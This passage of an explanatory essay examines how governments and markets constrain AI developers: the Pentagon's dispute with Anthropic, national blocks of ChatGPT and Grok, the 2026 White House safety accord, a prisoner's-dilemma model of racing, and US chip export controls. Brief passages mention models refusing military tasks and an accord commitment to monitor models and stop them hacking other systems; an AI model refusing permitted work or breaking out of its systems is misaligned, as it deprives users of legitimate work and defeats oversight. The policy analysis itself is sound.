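A government may be able to put effective pressure on a supplier without having the right to do so. Any customer can reject terms it dislikes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to switch, but she found that the government acted unlawfully when it went beyond refusing to buy and used powers no ordinary customer has, such as barring a company from every federal agency or labeling it an adversary of the United States.

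The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even without intending sabotage. This is a serious point, because a commander whose software refuses a task is no better off if the refusal was principled. But the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before installing it, and could reject a version that refused too much. The D.C. Circuit answered that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use by every contractor.

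Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 Act as a law against deliberate and deceptive subversion. She thought "manipulate" should have a meaning similar to the words listed before it, such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, makes the related objection that the ruling confuses open licence terms with hostile acts.

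I find Henderson's worry convincing. Congress has passed no law requiring AI companies to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But if the ruling stands, a defence secretary can demand this of any developer that wants to sell to Pentagon contractors, and the developer can't safely rely on limits that the Pentagon had accepted for two years.

### Marketplaces and app stores

A government can restrict a developer's sales more by pressuring cloud marketplaces than by ending its own purchases, because a few companies control the marketplaces. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to other customers after Hegseth's announcement, and that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic. These companies had financial reasons as well as principled ones, and a marketplace that earned little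 from a developer would have had less reason to take the risk.

The owner of a channel may also be the developer's competitor. Meta, which runs WhatsApp and has its own AI assistant, had restricted rival assistants' access to WhatsApp's business interface. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access during an antitrust investigation.

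App stores have limited power to cut AI developers off from users. Apple and Google can stop new downloads in a country within hours, but installed copies and the developer's website usually keep working. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores in February 2025, on the privacy regulator's advice, people who had already installed it could keep using it. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot, Grok, after users had made sexual images of real people without their consent, but both apps stayed in the stores.

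### National blocks of ChatGPT and Grok

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT to comply with the order, which was binding and backed by the threat of a fine. Indonesia and Malaysia used practical control instead in January 2026, when they cut off access to Grok over the sexual images it generated.

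| Service and country | Access stopped | Access returned | What the developer did first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | Explained its use of data, let people object to training on their data, and asked users to confirm their age |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | Restricted the editing of real people's photos into revealing images |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | The same, with written commitments to the government |

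Italy's order is good evidence of a constraint, because OpenAI added the features that the regulator had listed and access returned soon afterwards. But OpenAI had not rebuilt ChatGPT or retrained the model without Italians' data. It responded to the demand for age checks with a button on which users declare that they are over 18, which took very little work to add.

The effect of the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia is harder to isolate in the Grok case. xAI had begun limiting image generation the day before Indonesia acted, and it was facing an investigation by California's attorney general and pressure from Britain and the European Commission. The blocks may have added urgency, but xAI would probably have made some changes without them. Sun reports that Brazilian authorities judged the changes insufficient in February.

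### Do bans act faster than fines?

Sun lists "Bans move faster than fines" as one of ten enforcement patterns. Italy provides an unusually direct test because the same regulator used both against OpenAI. The company changed ChatGPT within four weeks of the ban order. The regulator imposed the €15 million fine in December 2024, some 21 months after the order, and a court annulled it in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. In the Grok case, Canada's privacy commissioner did not find a violation until June 2026, long after Malaysia had blocked the service and then restored access.

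Part of the difference is that a regulator can impose a temporary ban on suspicion, while a fine normally follows a finding that the company broke the law. The comparison also depends on which bans people remember. OpenAI and xAI could satisfy these regulators with fairly small changes, so access returned quickly and the bans look effective. China, however, has kept ChatGPT out for years without getting OpenAI to adopt its censorship rules.

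Like Italy's order, the Pentagon's exclusion took legal effect immediately, but nine months later Anthropic's two limits are still in place. Bans take effect sooner than fines, but they change a developer's conduct quickly only when remaining excluded would be worse for the developer than complying.

### When a developer would rather leave

Suppose Norwick makes $40 million a year in profit in one country. If the regulator there demands a clearer privacy notice that would cost $2 million, Norwick will comply. If the regulator demands a model trained without data from the country's citizens, which would cost $300 million, Norwick will probably leave. A regulator in a market worth $1 billion a year could get Norwick to retrain the model, and users elsewhere might get the retrained model too, because Norwick would rather maintain one model than two.

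Each side's bargaining power depended on its alternatives. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic because other developers wanted the Pentagon's business, but it needed a phase-out period because it couldn't replace Claude at once. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers. A small developer that earned most of its revenue from defence contractors would have been in a much weaker position, even under the narrower designation.

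Exclusion is least effective against models with downloadable weights. Kansas forbids its state agencies to use DeepSeek, according to Sun. A government can enforce such a rule on its own staff, but blocking DeepSeek's website and app nationwide does not affect the copies that companies and hobbyists run on their own machines.

Developers can also withhold a product before a government acts. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the European Union until July 2023, nearly four months after its first release, and added privacy controls after Ireland's regulator complained of having too little information. The delay is evidence that regulation constrained Google. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No government had ordered Anthropic to do this,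 and the company gave national security reasons.

Withholding a product pressures a government only if its citizens would miss the product. Three services that make fake nude images left Australia in June 2026, which is presumably what the online safety regulator wanted. The Pentagon, by contrast, did not want to lose Claude immediately. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth said the company would keep supplying the military for up to six months.

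## Voluntary commitments and self-imposed limits

Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025 and withheld its first Mythos-class model from the public in early 2026, both without a government order. Developers also make promises to governments and other institutions, and in autumn 2026 they made two sets in just over two months.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

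On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short list of safety commitments at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Duball calls the list the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but most other accounts call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

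The table lists the accord's four points as Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on the dates with a White House task force in early December.

| Commitment | What the company should do | Deadline |
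|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
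| Board committee | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that has not started its audit. The companies will also set their own minimum standards, a month after they hire the auditors who are supposed to check the controls. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's directors, whereas Illinois will require a public summary of each audit.

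The signatures are weak evidence that the accord constrains anyone. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and a company has little reason to draft a duty it would find painful. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken some of the steps in some form or had previously promised them. The external audit is the step most likely to constrain developers. If a developer without an external auditor hires one this month, the accord will probably have changed its conduct a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

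Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign, so two of the cloud companies best placed to cut off computing power to a developer that breaks its promises have made no commitment.

The accord states no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the new deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Austin's test depends on what the officials in charge could do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a Pentagon memorandum he wrote. The same administration took two models off the market in June. A developer's lawyers would probably consider these powers before letting a deadline pass, even though the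 accord doesn't mention them.

The other set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, is even looser. King Charles invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that works on relations with the United States, drafted the text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies agreed to its ten principles, which include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they do, they would be hard to enforce, because a developer and its critics could argue indefinitely over whether a model is honest by design.

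### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

The Biden White House obtained similar pledges in July 2023, when seven companies promised to make sure their AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Nine more joined later. The eight commitments included testing by outside experts, labels for AI-generated content and protection of unreleased model weights from theft.

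*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

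The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and a careful security team has good reasons not to publish its methods, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. A high score doesn't show that the pledge worked either, since OpenAI might have hired outside testers without it. The study's firmest finding is that two years after the promises, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. The 2026 accord could have the same problem, because its auditors report to the boards.

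### How a promise acquires legal force

A promise to a president is usually not a contract, because American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return. The government does not appear to have given the six companies anything for signing. A customer can make such a promise enforceable by writing it into a purchase agreement. If a bank's contract with Norwick requires yearly outside audits and Norwick skips one, the bank can end the contract or claim damages. Anthropic's two limits on military use were likewise contract terms that the Pentagon had accepted.

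Investors have a different remedy, because companies that sell securities may not mislead buyers about anything that matters to the price, including safety. In January 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of assuring investors that its dams met strict standards when it knew this one did not, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. Anthropic's stock market filing carries more legal risk than an ordinary press release, because investors who buy shares under such a filing can sue the company over an important false statement even if the mistake was honest.

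Whether a broken promise can support a fraud claim depends largely on how the company phrased it. Breaking a promise about the future is not in itself fraud, so the plaintiff normally has to show that the company never meant to keep it or that it misdescribed what it was already doing. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as ordinary boasting, and the accord's "robust internal controls" sounds much like that. By contrast, a court can check a specific claim such as "An independent auditor tested our controls in March and found them effective."

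Laws against deception protect the public as well as investors, and several states already rely on them in their suits against OpenAI. They can cover statements that look more like public relations than advertising. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over letters and press statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. A developer that falsely says it complies with the White House accord could face a similar suit.

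California law offers the most direct way to enforce the accord's promises. If a large developer includes one of them in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise.

Like SB 53, the other laws give a company a reason to promise less. Competition for customers and staff encourages it to promise more, and so does any statute that requires it to publish something.

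### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large and varied dataset. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models do what people intend).

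Anthropic stopped some work on more capable models but continues its smaller-scale research. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. This wait is unusual because it limits a developer's internal use of a model, which the June export order barely restricted.

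Other companies have also slowed down without an order. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House lunch.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026). One would expect a small effect when a single company pauses a single activity, because rivals keep training and Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to prepare a better run in January.

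That estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, and the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes that date. Six weeks of security work might prevent the theft of the next model's weights. But outsiders can't easily tell how much work Anthropic does in that time, or confirm when it originally planned to start. The company also decides for itself when its filters are good enough to resume releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called an earlier round of temporary slowdowns a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

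### Why waiting alone is expensive

Suppose Norwick has one competitor, Eastmere, and each has a model that needs two more months of safety work. Together the models will earn $1 billion in profit. The companies split this equally if they release at the same time, but if only one rushes, it takes $800 million and the other takes $200 million. Each rushed release also costs each company an average of $200 million, because a serious accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry.

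| | Eastmere waits | Eastmere rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Norwick waits** | Each earns $500 million | Norwick earns nothing, Eastmere $600 million |
| **Norwick rushes** | Norwick earns $600 million, Eastmere nothing | Each earns $100 million |

Whatever Eastmere does, Norwick earns $100 million more by rushing. Eastmere's managers reason the same way, so both companies rush and earn $100 million each, although each would have earned $500 million if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely say they would prefer to slow down.

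A law that gave each company an expected penalty of just over $100 million for rushing would lead both to wait instead. The penalty is far less than the $400 million each company gains when both wait, so both have a reason to support the law. Norwick would then rely on the state's willingness to punish Eastmere rather than on Eastmere's good intentions.

The result changes if the law covers only Norwick. Norwick waits, Eastmere rushes, and Norwick earns nothing, which is worse for it than having no law. This is the strongest commercial objection to national rules, since a foreign developer can be in Eastmere's position. The objection is weaker the further the foreign developer is behind. If the best Chinese models are several months behind, a six-week delay for every American developer would shrink the lead without ending it, but a two-year delay could end it.

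Companies could try to agree among themselves to hold back products, but antitrust law makes that risky, because such an agreement between competitors can be illegal even if their motive is safety. They would also have to detect cheating. Norwick would notice if Eastmere released a model early, but it might never learn that Eastmere had secretly started a training run. Anthropic accepted this point when it proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said the leading laboratories would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, and loosely compared this to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

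The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that the proposal was not a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic gave up six weeks without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. But the delay came three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index, and a company that is ahead loses less by waiting. It will be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions if the company keeps to its limits after a rival has clearly passed it.

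AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good for a shared rule to start with domestic regulation rather than a treaty, although the group's longer plan puts international coordination first.

### What Congress could require

Proposals for federal legislation in 2026 would have turned some of these voluntary practices into duties. They differ mainly in when officials could act and what they could do. One would give government evaluators access to each new frontier model for 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 under the current voluntary framework. If Norwick's model helped novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the evaluators would have time to find out, but a right of access alone would not let them stop the launch. Even so, if a new model would bring in $18.5 million a day (the invented figure used earlier for Anthropic), a compulsory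 45-day wait would cost about $830 million in revenue. Rivals would have to wait as well, so Norwick would lose fewer customers to them than if it had waited alone.

A power to block unsafe models would go further, because Norwick could not release its model until officials were satisfied with it. Congress would have to decide how safe a model must be, a question SB 53 avoids by letting each developer write its own framework. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would not create such a power. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and forbid them to deploy a model if they did not comply, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment matters more than the minimum penalty, which a leading developer could easily pay.

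An emergency shutdown power would apply after release, when testing has missed a problem or a model has started to cause harm. Officials stopped Fable 5 in June with an export law that covers foreigners and was not written for this purpose. A dedicated power could cover American users and a developer's own staff, and could set how much evidence officials need and how quickly a judge must review the order.

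None of these powers had become law by early December 2026. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Congress has also repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws, so supporters of those laws have a reason to distrust a weak federal law.

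Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong legislation had become much more likely. Interest groups have started to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have published new statements on regulation, and Bill Gates sent Congress a seven-point plan that includes a separate AI regulator, according to LaCasse.

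Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A bill based on the September accord might be the easiest for him to sign, because the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Such a law could add a penalty and let an official decide whether a company had broken its promise. But unless Congress also wrote the safety standards, each developer would still decide what its auditors had to check.

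## How chip export controls limit developers

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in America. Since October 2022 the US government has also tried to slow Chinese developers by denying them advanced chips.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. AMD sells a competing line, and Google designs its own with help from Broadcom. None of these companies manufactures its own advanced chips. They nearly always send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that makes chips for other firms.

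TSMC prints each design onto discs of silicon, layer by layer. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the pattern with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. It uses mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources that it builds in California. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers.

A fast processor sits idle while it waits for data, so TSMC mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Companies such as Foxconn and Supermicro then build the finished chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies and developers.

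| Step | Main firms | Home governments | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | None in commercial use |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Naura, AMEC |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
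| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Servers | Foxconn, Supermicro, Dell | Taiwan, United States | Inspur, Huawei |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the United States and a few allies are the only producers of advanced chips and many of the inputs. Each government can stop exports from its own territory, but under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can also cover chips made abroad with American technology or tools. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so TSMC needs an American licence to send a listed chip from Taiwan to Beijing.

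Allied export controls have more gaps than American ones. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that allied companies can keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries, and that the European Commission could impose export controls itself only if all 27 EU member states approved. The United States therefore bargains with its allies. In December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some new controls on chipmaking tools and expected them to announce their own in return, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). China can also restrict key supplies. A day after the new American controls appeared, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

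### How the rules recognise a chip

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by choosing a different precision.

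Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A second test, based on TPP divided by the chip's area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

Chipmaking tools are harder to classify because the same machine can make chips for missiles or washing machines. BIS lists some tools by their performance, such as how precisely a lithography machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next. It also controls tools by destination, so an American supplier may need a licence for an ordinary machine if a Chinese factory will use it to make advanced chips.

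Nvidia used each definition of a restricted chip to design one it could still sell. The 2022 rule covered fast chips only if they also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia slowed that connection without reducing the calculating speed and sold the result as the H800. After BIS dropped the connection test, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, making it well suited to inference. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) describes both chips as falling just under the latest threshold.

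| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to the H800 |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China |
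| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again, for 15% of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much faster H200, for 25% |
| January 2026 | BIS publishes the conditions for H200 licences |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips abroad and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

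BIS halted H20 sales with an is-informed letter, and the administration reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change. The 15% share gave the US government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to restrict. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff in 2026 to approve H200 licences faster. Chinese developers can't easily plan long training programmes around a supply that depends on the next summit, and the same uncertainty makes it risky for them to rely on Nvidia at all.

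### What may be sold to China in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current terms. Officials consider applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. They normally refuse applications for faster chips. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, so the bureau seems to have set them to fit existing products.

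| Chip | Approximate TPP | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | BIS presumes refusal |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | Made in China |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Case-by-case licence |

To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out prohibited users, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

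The easier review applies only to chips for use in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. If Alibaba applies for H200s, officials will consider the application on its merits if the chips are for a data centre in Shanghai, but will start from a presumption of denial if they are for one in Malaysia.

The government collects its 25% share through an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States for testing, where they incur the tariff before they go on to China.

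The US government approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the chips (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She gave no reason. Nvidia can afford to stop, since it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter, about 45 times as much.

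### How much compute Chinese developers have

China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

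China has plenty of electricity, so a power shortage can't explain this. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, was roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would have equalled about 160,000 H100s. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using by the end of 2025.

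Huawei's chips have since improved. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for inference, at least for one model. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for training a frontier model, where thousands of chips must exchange data constantly and one failure can interrupt them all. But DeepSeek can use any Nvidia chips it no longer needs for customers to train models.

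The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months after 2023. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips by training efficiently and learning from American models' answers. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) reports that CNBC expects the gap to widen through 2027 if Washington restricts both chips and this copying.

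Developers have openly acknowledged the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In a December 2025 report, DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge to having used less training compute than its leading competitors. A month later Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

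Such statements are consistent with the physical evidence, and companies that make them reveal a weakness to customers and investors. The statements can also be self-serving, since a chip shortage is a respectable excuse for a weaker model. These companies were constrained in the sense used here, because with more chips they would almost certainly have trained larger models or run more experiments.

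### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy servers openly in a country where the sale is legal, then send them on with false papers. Nvidia often sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to distributors, and each sale makes the chips harder to track. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, although less than 2% of its shipments went there. The company explained that customers centralise their invoices in Singapore. The difference therefore does not measure smuggling, but it shows that invoices are weak evidence of where chips end up.

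Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, this would be equivalent to roughly a million H100s, not far short of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the equivalent could be higher.

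Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade, so the probability of being caught and convicted, Becker's p, looks low. In October 2025 the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in about seven months. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the think tank's median estimate for 2024.

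Nvidia long denied that chip diversion was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that press reports have linked to possible diversion. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software to help detect diverted chips.

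According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), the committee's chair, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and other lawmakers wanted to subpoena its board. A supplier can sell more chips if it doesn't look for smuggling, though an investigation may end those extra sales.

### Stockpiles and rented chips

Chinese companies also bought many chips before each restriction took effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that was legal to sell to China until the autumn 2023 rule. Huawei got processors from TSMC through an intermediary, apparently in breach of American rules. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them, enough for up to a million Ascend 910Cs, which use two each. Because of these stocks, judging the 2023 rule by Chinese models released a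 year later mostly meant measuring what developers could do with chips they already owned.

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could also rent restricted chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them from Beijing over the internet. The companies involved generally regarded this as legal because the chips never entered China. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule changed this when it took effect on 19 November. BIS normally drafts its own rules, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote this one.

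A seller now needs a licence for listed chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Even at full rated speed, 760 H100s would take about 11 weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, and more than two years to perform 10²⁶, the Californian one. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough compute to serve many foreign customers, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

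Renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings does not avoid the rule if the buildings are linked to work as a unit, because BIS counts them together, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm says the rule also covers chips whose owner changes their use after importing them. BIS also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, which suggests that renting was a substantial source of compute. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models in China and serve some users from abroad.

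The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to control remote use of chips without tying its rules to a chip's shipment. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has apparently not voted on it, so it may expire with the current Congress. In the meantime, the November rule has much of the same effect, but a future administration could withdraw it, and a court might reject some of its claims about earlier rentals.

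### China's own limits on foreign chips

The Chinese government has also limited its developers' access to foreign chips. In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip and then discouraged companies from buying it. Later that year, according to Reuters, officials told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

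Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if these chips went there under licence, only Beijing is now blocking their delivery. An H200 has the same rated computing speed as an H100, so the stored chips would nearly match SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

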